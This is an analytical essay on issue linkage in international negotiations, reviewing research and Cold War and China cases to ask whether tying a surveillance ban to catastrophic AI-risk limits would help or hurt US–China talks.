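The people under surveillance have the strongest reason to object, and in some countries they can sue the government or vote it out. *Linkage Politics*, a theoretical article, describes how domestic and international punishments can reinforce each other, so that strong incentives to cooperate at one level make up for weak ones at the other. A democracy could use the threat of punishment at home to make its promise believable. Where citizens cannot safely protest or sue, foreign governments would have to do nearly all the enforcing.

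## How often has linkage worked, in past negotiations and in experiments?

Nobody can give an overall success rate for linkage, because successful negotiations leave much better records than failed ones. Researchers can count the clauses in an archived treaty, but talks that collapse may leave only a few letters, which may not mention that one side offered to add an issue. A researcher who looked only at treaties would find many packages that worked and none that failed.

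Poast points out this weakness in research on vote trading among American legislators. The economist Thomas Stratmann found that legislators who voted for an amendment favoured by cities were also likely to vote for ones favoured by labour and farm interests, which suggests vote trading. But Stratmann studied only votes where observers had reported a trade. Without similar votes where nobody traded, we can't tell from his study what the trades achieved.

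Even when failed talks are counted, comparing success rates with and without linkage can be misleading, because negotiators choose when to add an issue. Suppose friendly governments reach agreement in 80% of their talks and wary ones in 30%, and adding an issue changes neither rate. If nine out of ten offers to add an issue come in friendly talks, 75% of the talks with offers will succeed. If the talks without offers are evenly split between friendly and wary governments, only 55% of those will succeed. Linkage will then seem to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points when it has no effect.

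The bias can also run the other way. If negotiators mostly add issues to rescue talks that are going badly, those talks will fail more often than the rest, and linkage will look harmful even when it helps.

### European military alliances

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, searched diplomatic histories for failed alliance negotiations and added them to an existing database of signed alliances. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each involving at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

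Poast treated each negotiation as one case, however many states took part. Researchers often split a group of states into pairs instead, which can be misleading. For example, Belgium and Turkey are allies because both joined NATO, but they probably joined because of the United States rather than each other.

Poast matched each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, to reduce the bias from negotiators choosing when to make offers. In negotiations between 1860 and 1945, offering trade cooperation raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points.

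That figure is probably too high, because historians may have failed to mention some offers in talks that came to nothing. For example, suppose 8 of 10 talks with a recorded offer succeeded, along with 50 of 100 talks without one, a difference of 30 points. If three of the failed talks in the second group did include an offer, the success rates become 8 out of 13 and 50 out of 97, and the difference falls to 10 points. When Poast allowed for missing offers, the largest possible effect was 23 points. I would quote the 36 only alongside that upper limit.

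Poast later applied the same method to the years from 1815 to 1859 and got the opposite result, with a trade offer lowering the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. This was statistically significant, but Poast advises great caution because the sample was small. Only 12 of all 308 negotiations included a trade offer and 8 included an offer of aid, so the estimates for both periods depend on very few cases.

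Poast had expected trade offers to be less useful before 1860, because European governments did not value free trade much until Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier treaty that year. In the 1840s, the British free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden thought it better not to urge free trade on foreigners, because they were so suspicious of British motives that urging it would only help their own protectionists.

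#### A benefit or a demand

In one early case, from 1816, Spain wanted British help to suppress rebellions in its colonies. Britain would help only if Spain opened those colonies to trade, and Spain refused. Poast counts this as an offer to expand the talks to trade, but for Spain the trade clause was more a condition of British help than an offer.

After 1860, a trade clause was more often something the other side wanted, so Poast's positive result is mainly evidence about adding benefits. A surveillance ban would be a demand on any government that relies on surveillance, so it is more like the British condition of 1816. One refusal two centuries ago is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fishing and shipyard example. Even offering a benefit can fail if the other side doesn't want it enough. In 1877 Britain asked Austria–Hungary how much money it wanted in return for an alliance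 against Russia, but the two countries did not form one.

Poast argues, as he does about buffer states, that if linkage worked for military alliances, it should work in less dangerous negotiations. But a surveillance ban might threaten the survival of the government that accepted it, which a trade clause usually did not.

Another reason for caution is that only about 6% of the negotiations included an economic offer, even though the tactic seems to have worked well after 1860. Poast takes this as a sign that linkage is a burden for governments, since a trade clause can be unpopular at home and officials have to make sure the country complies with it. If governments made offers only when those burdens were small, the tactic could do worse where they are large.

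Matching cannot remove this doubt entirely. For the earlier period, Poast matched negotiations on the size of the smallest army involved, geography, the number of states, nearby crises and several other features, but no such list can include what an ambassador privately knew about how eager the other government was.

Other large studies don't fill the gap. Davis did not record actual offers, and Hafner-Burton studied what governments did after signing, as did Poast in his work on buffer states.

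### Who adds and removes issues in climate talks?

McKibben (2014), in *To Link or Not to Link?*, studied which governments try to change the agenda, using data from the United Nations climate talks in Bali in 2007 and Copenhagen in 2009. According to McKibben's web appendix, the coding relied on recordings of the meetings because the published daily summaries left out many statements and did not always name the country speaking.

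Countries tried to add an issue in about 21% of McKibben's observations and to remove one in about 11%. McKibben counted a country as adding an issue if it proposed a new topic or a new working group to discuss one, as when Sierra Leone asked in Copenhagen for a discussion of forest law enforcement, governance and trade. A country counted as removing an issue if it proposed dropping a topic or moving it elsewhere, as when Brazil wanted to put off any decision on carbon capture and storage until later conferences.

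McKibben also estimated how much room for trades each agenda offered, based on how far countries' positions on the issues overlapped. Countries that were vulnerable to climate change and too poor to adapt easily would suffer most if the talks failed. They were less likely to add an issue when there was more room for trades, perhaps because they worried that a new issue would endanger a deal they needed.

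Countries with high carbon emissions, which would pay the most under an agreement, became more likely to try to remove issues when there was more room for trades. This pattern did not appear among countries with little to lose from an agreement.

If AI talks followed the same pattern, the governments most afraid of an AI catastrophe would hesitate to add a surveillance ban to an agenda that already offered good trades. Requests to remove issues would tend to come from governments that expected to give up a lot in an agreement. Such a government might ask to drop surveillance because it could accept the rest, or because it wanted as little agreement as possible. The other side would have to judge the motive by what that government offered once surveillance was off the agenda.

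The climate data can't show whether adding an issue worked, because they record what countries proposed, not how each proposal affected the final outcome. They also miss anything that governments traded in private. McKibben acknowledges that some of the measures are coarse. For example, a country that said nothing about an issue counted as moderately flexible on it, although it might have been silent because it didn't intend to change its position.

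### Package offers in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can record every offer and know exactly what each side wants. In *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) examined offers that cover at least two issues. For example, a buyer makes a multi-issue offer by proposing to pay $35,000 for a television series, with half paid in advance. If the buyer proposed only the price and left the payment date for later, that would be a single-issue offer.

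Multi-issue offers can help negotiators who don't trust each other, because each side reveals a little through its offers without handing over a list of priorities that the other could exploit. Suppose a seller rejects the buyer's offer and proposes a lower price with full payment in advance. The buyer can infer that the seller cares more about getting the money early than about the price.

Yao and colleagues first combined the results of 25 papers, covering 1,728 negotiating pairs or groups. They measured the correlation between each type of offer and joint gains, the total value of the deal to both sides. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rose together, and 0 would mean they had no straight-line relationship.

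| Type of offer | Correlation with joint gains |
|---|---|
| Multi-issue | 0.31 |
| Single-issue | −0.23 |
| Both types counted together | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.31 is moderate and corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in joint gains. The correlation stayed the same when Yao and colleagues controlled for how openly the negotiators shared information and how hard they pressed each other for concessions. It was similar in Western and non-Western samples (0.32 and 0.35) but much weaker among business students (0.09).

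They then ran two studies of their own. In one, 96 Chinese senior managers negotiated in 48 pairs over the sale of a cartoon to a television station. The two sides had opposite interests on price and the same interest in a second cartoon. Both could gain by trading concessions on payment terms for concessions on how many times the station could show the series. Less trusting managers made a larger share of multi-issue offers.

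The value came from offers that traded the two issues on which the sides had different priorities. Using these offers correlated with joint gains at 0.37, while other multi-issue offers had no clear relationship with joint gains. But the other offers still seemed to help the managers find the trades. The pairs that did best tended to make many multi-issue offers early, before they knew what to trade, and to propose the valuable trades towards the end.

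In the other study, 69 pairs of Chinese undergraduates negotiated online for 15 minutes. The researchers told members of some pairs (the high-trust group) that their partners had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and told the rest (the low-trust group) that their partners had not been fully honest on some questions. Low-trust pairs made more multi-issue offers, and their average joint gains were almost the same as those of high-trust pairs (4.65 and 4.66). Among low-trust pairs, those that made more multi-issue offers did better, while sharing information had no clear effect.

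The researchers assigned trust at random but let the students choose their own offers, so more able negotiators might have made more multi-issue offers and also reached better deals for other reasons. Yao and colleagues cite older experiments that did control the type of offer. In one from 1976, pairs limited to single-issue offers reached worse deals or failed to agree more often. Both newer studies also found that multi-issue offers improved understanding of a partner's priorities only among people who tended to think about objects in relation to their surroundings, as measured by a picture-matching task.

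Every pair in the two newer studies reached an agreement, so these studies can't show whether packages prevent talks from failing. The participants also received a fixed list of issues, so the results support trading across issues already under negotiation, not adding new ones. American and Chinese officials who distrusted each other could benefit from exchanging packages on catastrophic-risk limits alone, without adding surveillance. For example, they could trade a lower cap on training for less intrusive inspections.

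### How many issues are too many?

In *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pooled results from many studies of negotiations in which both sides could gain, to examine how the number of issues relates to joint gains and to failure to agree. The analysis of joint gains covered 38,063 negotiations, and the analysis of failure to agree covered 21,271. The researchers suspected that extra issues might help only up to a point, because they give negotiators more to trade but also more to keep track of.

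They found that the number of issues made no clear difference to joint gains up to three issues, but that joint gains fell as the number rose beyond three. In *Negotiation Research* (2022), an earlier university article from Leuphana, Warsitzka recommended concentrating on about three or four core issues in complex negotiations.

Talks on catastrophic-risk limits would probably involve more than three issues even without surveillance. Governments would have to settle what to limit, how to inspect it, how to treat countries with fewer chips and what to do about violations. But diplomats have months, specialist staff and committees to divide the work, so their threshold could be much higher than that of students with only an hour.

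The number of issues had no clear effect on how often the negotiators failed to agree. This is mildly reassuring for people who want a broad AI agenda, because it suggests that adding issues does not by itself make talks collapse. But both sides in these exercises had something to gain from a deal, so we can learn little from them about adding an issue that one side would give up a lot to avoid. The comparison is also across different studies, so the exercises with many issues may have differed from the others in other ways too.

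### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people reject a package deal if it requires them to give up a "sacred value", something they believe they must not trade for any material benefit. For example, a parent would not sell a child, and a higher offer would probably insult the parent more than tempt them.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this in 2007 with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants read about hypothetical peace deals that required their side to compromise over an issue such as land or refugees' right to return. Some read about the compromise alone, while others read about the same compromise with either a material benefit added or the other side also giving up something it held sacred.

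The material benefit made people who considered the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced that opposition, even though it brought these people no material gain. The researchers randomly assigned the versions people read, so differences between the negotiators who choose to make each offer can't explain the different reactions.

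In 2010, Morteza Dehghani, Atran and colleagues published a survey of Iranians about their country's nuclear programme that included similar experiments. For a fairly small minority, nuclear energy had become a sacred value, and offers of economic rewards or threats of penalties made them angrier and less willing to accept a deal. The same pattern did not appear for nuclear weapons. The result matters for new technologies because it suggests people can come to regard even a modern energy programme as sacred.

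Both studies measured reactions to hypothetical deals, and the participants had no power to accept or reject a real one. People who say they would never compromise may do so when a real deal offers peace. Leaders may also have reasons to sound more rigid than they are. In 2009 Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod that he would never accept the existence of Israel. He may have meant it, but a leader willing to bargain might have said the same thing.

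*What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review of research by scholars in this tradition, concludes that business-like negotiations would probably fail in such conflicts, and warns that programmes relying mainly on buying off committed extremists could backfire.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports more hopeful results. Researchers asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to value different parts of a possible peace agreement. On average, both groups valued 55 of the 256 possible packages above the status quo. The most popular packages brought practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites and prisoner releases. The common ground also included the largely symbolic recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people.

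These results are compatible with the earlier experiments, because a minority can find a package intolerable even if the population as a whole prefers it to the status quo. The popular packages combined practical and symbolic concessions, so the results don't show that practical benefits alone would be enough. These packages also had more support than ones that included an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains, which suggests that negotiators may reach a deal more easily if they leave out some of the hardest questions.

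None of these experiments tested officials and security agencies, the people who would matter most for surveillance. Many of them may want to keep their systems for practical reasons, and if so, a large enough benefit could in principle change their minds. But if they see control over domestic security as a matter of national sovereignty, an offer of advanced chips in return for a ban might offend them. They might respond better to a promise by other governments to accept the same limits on their own agencies.

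Supporters of a ban could react the same way. People who regard freedom from mass surveillance as a basic right might be angry if their government dropped the ban in return for a stricter cap on AI training, even if they valued the cap. A government that intended to trade away its demand for a ban would therefore have to present that demand carefully at home, because its own supporters might later block the trade.

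## What happened when contested issues were tied to deals with Moscow and Beijing?

A surveillance ban would require a government to give up some control over its own citizens. Western governments have made demands of that kind on Moscow and Beijing before. In three of the four cases below, a communist government resisted the added issue. In the fourth, at Reykjavik, Moscow added the issue and Washington resisted it.

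| Case | Issues tied together | Option or condition? | What the resisting side would get | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | Borders and human rights | Condition for signing, with no penalty for a breach | Moscow: wider acceptance of Europe's post-war borders | All 35 states signed | Moscow expected to ignore the human-rights promises |
| Jackson–Vanik, 1974–75 | Trade status and emigration | Condition in law, which the president could waive | Moscow: lower tariffs and a little credit | Moscow rejected the trade agreement | A separate cap on credit |
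| Reykjavik, 1986 | Missile cuts and limits on missile defence | Condition, which Gorbachev partly dropped in 1987 | Washington: deep cuts in Soviet missiles | No deal, then a separate missile treaty | Less Soviet fear of missile defence, and further Soviet concessions |
| China, 1993–94 | Trade status and human rights | Condition with a one-year deadline | Beijing: the trade status it already had | Clinton dropped the condition | Beijing might have refused even a believable threat |

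### Borders and human rights at Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe included the United States, Canada and almost every European state. It ended in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, when 35 leaders signed its Final Act. Diplomats had sorted the subjects under negotiation into "baskets". One held ten principles for relations between states, another covered trade and science, and the "third basket" covered contacts between people, such as family visits and access to foreign newspapers.

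Moscow had been asking for a European security conference since 1954. The Second World War had moved the Soviet border west and divided Germany, and no general peace treaty had confirmed the new borders. West Germany accepted them in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted the rest of Europe and the United States to endorse them too.

The Final Act gave Moscow most of this. The signatories promised to treat one another's frontiers as inviolable. But West Germany, which still hoped for reunification, secured a sentence allowing frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement. According to Sadigbayli's *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act* (2022), governments also negotiated at length over how a people's right to self-determination fitted with a state's right to keep its territory.

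In return, Moscow accepted a principle on human rights and the third basket. The conference worked by consensus, so Western governments could hold up the closing summit until they got something on both. By the end, they were not asking for much. In December 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American and French presidents would finish the third basket quickly if Moscow made "at least a small gesture". *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1974) also records that the two presidents would accept any wording on peaceful border changes that Moscow and West Germany could agree on.

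Moscow saw little risk in the human-rights promises because nobody could enforce them. The Final Act was a political declaration rather than a treaty, and another of its principles ruled out intervention in a state's internal affairs. Dobrynin later recalled that the human-rights text alarmed several Soviet leaders, and that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Moscow would get its border declaration at signing and could decide later how much of the rest to honour.

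Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the Final Act to challenge their governments, although many Western critics had thought it a victory for Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the whole text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report violations of it. Czechoslovak dissidents cited it in Charter 77, their 1977 appeal for civil rights. All ten principles were "of primary significance", in the wording reprinted in *Conference on Security Cooperation in Europe*, so communist governments could not easily argue that the one on borders counted for more than the others. The conference also held follow-up meetings, where Western diplomats could name individual prisoners.

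The police showed little restraint at first. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by 1982 arrests and forced emigration had left the Moscow group with so few members that it disbanded.

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Helsinki commitments nevertheless helped end communist rule, because they gave dissidents an audience abroad and a standard their own governments had signed. Sceptics point instead to the failing Soviet economy and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985 and refused to use force to keep Eastern Europe's governments in power. Helsinki probably did more to expose abuses than to prevent them in its first ten years. The promises became more useful once Moscow had a leader who wanted better relations with the West.

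A much narrower demand secured Orlov's own release. In September 1986, President Reagan agreed to meet Gorbachev at Reykjavik on condition that Moscow free Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist accused of spying, and 25 dissidents, including Orlov. Gorbachev accepted, according to the Politburo record summarised in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006).

### Soviet trade and emigration

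Moscow rejected an American demand about Soviet citizens only months before it signed the Final Act. In August 1972 it had begun charging people who wanted to emigrate for their higher education. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars and mainly affected Jews who hoped to move to Israel or the United States, as Pregelj (2005) explains in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a survey written for Congress.

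That October, the two governments signed a trade agreement promising the Soviet Union "most-favoured-nation" status, meaning the tariffs that America charged most countries. Congress still had to authorise it. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to withhold that status, along with government-backed credit, from any communist country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving. The final version let the president waive this rule after receiving assurances about a country's future conduct.

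The threat seemed to work while the bill was still pending. According to Pregelj, Moscow stopped charging the education fee in late 1972, and Jewish emigration reached a new high in 1973. The usual counts, rounded here, run as follows:

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | |
| 1972 | 32,000 | Moscow introduces the fee; Jackson and Vanik propose their condition |
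| 1973 | 35,000 | The House of Representatives passes the condition in December |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Kissinger negotiates with Jackson; Congress passes the Trade Act |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1979 | 51,000 | The two governments sign a strategic arms treaty |
| 1984 | 900 | Relations are at a low point |

Kissinger spent much of 1974 looking for a compromise. In October he wrote to Jackson describing the assurances Moscow had given him. Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 emigrants a year as a benchmark, and celebrated the arrangement in front of reporters at the White House. Eight days after the exchange, Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had promised any such increase. Moscow published the letter on 18 December, as Congress was finishing the bill. In January 1975 Moscow refused to accept the trade agreement on the new terms.

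Emigration then fell further, and Kissinger blamed Congress. In a later speech reported in JTA's *Kissinger*, he argued that the open link had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration" and deprived the United States of its economic leverage. The figures only partly support this. Emigration had already dropped by about two-fifths in 1974, before the condition became law, and it reached 51,000 in 1979 while the condition was still in force. It followed the general state of relations more closely than the law. By 1979 Moscow wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty, and it may also have hoped for a trade waiver.

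Kissinger may even have encouraged Moscow to hold emigration down. At a lunch on 15 January 1975, he and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised the Soviet government not to increase it for the time being, according to *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1975). They reasoned that an increase would encourage the opponents of better relations, while a steady level would help the White House persuade Congress to change the law. This account comes from Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who had reason to show Moscow that the White House was on its side.

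#### The cap on credit

Congress had also set a four-year, $300 million cap on new loans to the Soviet Union from the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had proposed the cap, partly out of anger at Soviet conduct during the 1973 Middle East war. The cap may have mattered more to Moscow than the emigration rule.

Soviet leaders had hoped for billions of dollars to develop Siberian gas and oil. Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that $75 million a year was next to nothing for two such large economies. Kissinger had paid so little attention to the credit bill that he telephoned an aide during their talk to check what was in it. The next day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told President Ford, "They won't do anything for $300 million", and doubted that Moscow would accept the trade status on such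 terms.

Jackson naturally preferred this explanation. He argued at a news conference that Moscow cared much less about emigration than about large credits (JTA, *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*). More than 100 Soviet Jews also blamed the credit limit in a letter, according to JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*. They wanted to keep American pressure on their government, so they too had a reason to defend the amendment.

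But the cap can't be the whole explanation. When one of Jackson's aides suggested raising it to $1 billion, Kissinger warned that this might not be enough if the other conditions stayed, and Dobrynin confirmed it. Gromyko's October letter had also objected to the emigration promises before Congress finished work on the cap. Dobrynin may have complained about interference because it seemed more dignified than complaining about money, but he complained freely about both.

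The two causes could have worked together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tariff status was worth 1 to Moscow and the hoped-for credits 4, while submitting to a public emigration test meant a loss of 3. Moscow would have gained 2 from the original deal. If the cap cut the value of the credits to 0.5, Moscow would lose 1.5 and refuse. Without the emigration test, it would have gained 1.5 even with the cap. With a $1 billion cap, the credits would be worth about 1.7, and Moscow would still lose about 0.3 if the test remained.

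Moscow could also buy elsewhere. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger passed on to Ford an FBI source's report that Dobrynin had said Brezhnev's government intended to expand trade with Western Europe and Asia "in a big way". Kissinger later complained in his San Francisco speech that other industrial countries had stepped in with credit and technology.

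Other communist governments accepted the same condition. The United States had granted waivers to 25 countries by 2005, according to Pregelj. Romania took one in 1975, when it was trying to gain some independence from Moscow, but gave up its trade status in 1988 as American criticism of its human-rights record grew. Moscow's refusal therefore does not show that such a link always fails.

### Missile cuts and missile defence at Reykjavik

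In Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev proposed halving both sides' strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons and removing all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would keep to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. That would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a missile shield.

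This link was substantive because cutting missiles makes a shield more valuable. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would let through 5,500 out of 6,000, but only 100 out of 600. Soviet leaders feared that after deep cuts the United States could strike first and then use its shield to stop whatever the Soviet Union had left.

The link was weaker for intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and the two leaders settled their main differences over them on the second morning. Gorbachev agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the count and to keep only 100 Soviet warheads in Asia, and Reagan accepted. Gorbachev then asked when the Americans would start making concessions and turned to the ABM Treaty, according to the American record of that session, a U.S. Department of State *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

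By evening they had lost that agreement and everything else. Reagan suggested leaving the question of which tests the ABM Treaty allowed to a later meeting in Washington. Gorbachev answered that "without that there was no package", according to the record of the last session, another U.S. Department of State *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Reagan had promised the American public that he would not give up SDI and expected serious political damage at home if he did. Gorbachev expected his colleagues to call him a fool if he accepted tests in space.

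Both men may have been describing real limits on what they could get accepted at home. A contributor to a volume edited by Drell and Shultz thinks Gorbachev probably could not go beyond the negotiating points the Politburo had approved. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet defence ministry had agreed to give up the intermediate-range missiles only as part of the package.

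#### Untying the package

Gorbachev first tried to soften the condition. By 30 October he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were discussing a new position allowing tests in the air and on the ground but not in space. When Shevardnadze raised the subject with Secretary of State George Shultz in November, Shultz refused to discuss it. By then Reagan's government was heading into the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and illegal funding of Nicaraguan rebels.

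In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, visited Moscow and warned that the package was blocking progress. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, then wrote a long memorandum urging Moscow to untie it. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that his argument had surprisingly little to do with Soviet security. Yakovlev thought that Reagan was weak, that the American right was strong, and that Moscow needed to make a bold offer if it wanted any arms agreement before Reagan left office. He also wanted to limit the damage that Moscow's first nuclear test in well over a year, due the next day, would do to its image in Europe.

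The Politburo agreed on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Other changes made it easier to untie the package. Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, and two summits had made him less afraid of an American attack. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly for a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. If Gorbachev had still feared SDI as much as he did in 1985, he might have kept the package together and ended up without a treaty.

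Moscow also made large concessions after February. It accepted very intrusive inspections and agreed to destroy its intermediate-range missiles in Asia. It gave up 239 new Oka missiles, although it maintained that their range was too short for the treaty to cover. The Soviet military strongly opposed giving up the Oka. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze avoided its objections by keeping Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, out of the meeting with Shultz until they had made the offer. West Germany removed another obstacle in August by promising to scrap its own Pershing missiles.

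Untying the package was therefore necessary for the treaty, but not enough to secure it. The United States had rejected the package and shown no sign of changing its mind, so only a separate agreement was possible. Without the later concessions, separate negotiations could have failed too.

The talks on strategic weapons are a rough comparison, because Moscow kept them tied to missile defence. They were still unfinished when the INF Treaty was signed. Frank Carlucci, the American defence secretary, told Akhromeyev that Congress would reject any strategic treaty that seemed to undermine SDI. Moscow dropped that link too in September 1989, and the two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. Disagreements over how to count the weapons on bombers and what to do about cruise missiles at sea also delayed the treaty.

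The failed package may also have helped the later treaty. Gorbachev made his early concessions on intermediate-range missiles hoping to limit SDI, and he could not easily take them back. If the Americans had insisted on separate talks from the start, he might have offered less. If so, the link hurt the Soviet side, which gave up missiles without getting limits on missile defence.

### China's trade status

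The Jackson–Vanik amendment also applied to China, which had received normal trade status through yearly waivers since 1980. Emigration was rarely a problem, because Washington did not want China to send millions of people abroad. But after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, each renewal gave Congress a chance to demand wider human-rights conditions. President George H. W. Bush vetoed bills that would have imposed them.

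Bill Clinton had criticised Bush's policy in the 1992 campaign. In May 1993 he renewed China's status for a year and warned in a statement that the next renewal would depend on "significant progress" in human rights (Clinton 1993, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). His executive order required China to help meet the goals of the emigration law and to honour an agreement on prison-made goods. It also asked for overall progress on political prisoners, prison conditions, Tibet's culture and foreign broadcasts.

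Beijing partly met the narrower demands. It resolved the emigration cases Washington had raised and agreed on procedures for checking prison factories. It also freed a few well-known dissidents but detained others, some just before Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in March 1994. That May, Christopher reported that China had not made significant progress overall. Clinton renewed China's trade status anyway and announced that he would "delink" human rights from future renewals, The Independent reported.

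#### Why Beijing could doubt the threat

China had more trade to lose. The Independent put Chinese exports to the United States at $31 billion a year and American exports to China at $8 billion. But if Clinton had carried out the threat, Americans would have borne much of the cost. Importers and shoppers would have paid much higher tariffs, and aircraft makers and farmers expected Beijing to retaliate by buying from Europe or elsewhere.

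American companies lobbied hard for renewal, and Clinton's own economic officials were openly sceptical of the link. Washington also needed Chinese help, as North Korea was then close to a confrontation with the United States over its nuclear programme. Clinton began his announcement by citing China's nuclear weapons, its veto at the United Nations and the shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of Korea, according to the White House transcript, *President Clinton Press Conference on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994).

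Suppose that withdrawing the trade status would have done Clinton's government 4 units of harm, and backing down would have done it 1 unit, through embarrassment. The government would be better off backing down, and Chinese leaders who could see this had little reason to concede much. They could also see that Clinton had only one large penalty, whether China fell slightly or far short of his conditions. The threat of a penalty that did the United States only 0.5 units of harm would have been easier to believe. Clinton did impose a small penalty in the same announcement, when he banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

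At a White House (1994) briefing, one of Clinton's officials defended the year-old order, arguing that it had brought some progress but had "taken us as far as it could take us". The small concessions give the claim of progress some support, although Beijing might have made a few of them anyway to smooth relations.

A more believable threat might also have failed. China's leaders had used the army to stay in power only five years earlier, and they had made clear that they would not make concessions under pressure. If they thought that freeing their opponents would endanger Communist Party rule, they might have preferred to lose the American market. Dropping the condition protected trade, but it did not bring the lasting progress on political rights that Clinton hoped for, and China's government kept jailing its critics.

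### What the comparison suggests

The resisting side accepted the added issue at Helsinki, where it got something it had wanted for twenty years. In the trade deal with Moscow, Congress demanded more and offered less in return. Clinton offered Beijing only what it already had. But even a large reward failed at Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered far deeper cuts than American officials had expected and Reagan still refused because he had publicly promised to protect SDI.

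The same Soviet leaders were handling Helsinki and the trade deal at the same time. On 9 January 1975, days before the trade agreement collapsed, Ford assured Brezhnev that the European conference must succeed, in a letter quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Brezhnev's government was willing to sign human-rights language that year, but not on the terms Congress was offering. At Helsinki, Moscow could make a general promise in return for an immediate benefit, while under the Trade Act it had to satisfy an American president about its conduct, with a yearly review.

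Vague wording can make a promise easier to sign but also easier to ignore, as Orlov discovered. It also works only if both sides can accept the uncertainty. Reagan's suggestion at Reykjavik would have left open which missile-defence tests were allowed, but Gorbachev thought Soviet safety depended on the answer.

Narrow demands fared better than broad ones. Moscow dropped its education fee and released Orlov, and Beijing dealt with a list of emigration cases. Outsiders could easily check each of these concessions, and each left the government's wider control intact. The concessions may have been possible because they left that control intact, so they are weak evidence that a government would give up a whole system of control.

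Credibility matters too, but a believable threat can still fail. The emigration condition was law, so Moscow had good reason to think that the United States would withhold the benefits. It rejected the deal because the benefits were no longer worth the concessions. Clinton threatened to take away something that mattered more to China, but he had too much to lose by carrying out the threat.

Four cases are too few to establish these suggestions as a rule. A deal can be generous or not, vague or precise, and backed by a believable threat or not. That makes eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the leaders, the state of the economy and the risk of war. They are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they poorly represent the many negotiations in which officials quietly added an issue or left one out. Romania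 accepted the emigration condition in 1975, and including that case would make the condition look less hopeless.

Whether each case counts as a success also depends on the goal and the date. Helsinki would have looked like a success in 1975 if the goal was to get signatures. Judged by the treatment of dissidents, it would have looked like a failure in 1982, but perhaps not by 1989.

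## Would tying a surveillance ban to catastrophic-risk limits help or hurt AI talks with China?

The United States and China are not yet negotiating limits on catastrophic AI risks. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. A demand for a surveillance ban would therefore come before either side had much of an agreement to lose.

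### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The newsletter aisafetychina said this probably ended a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. But the White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covered aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths and omitted AI.

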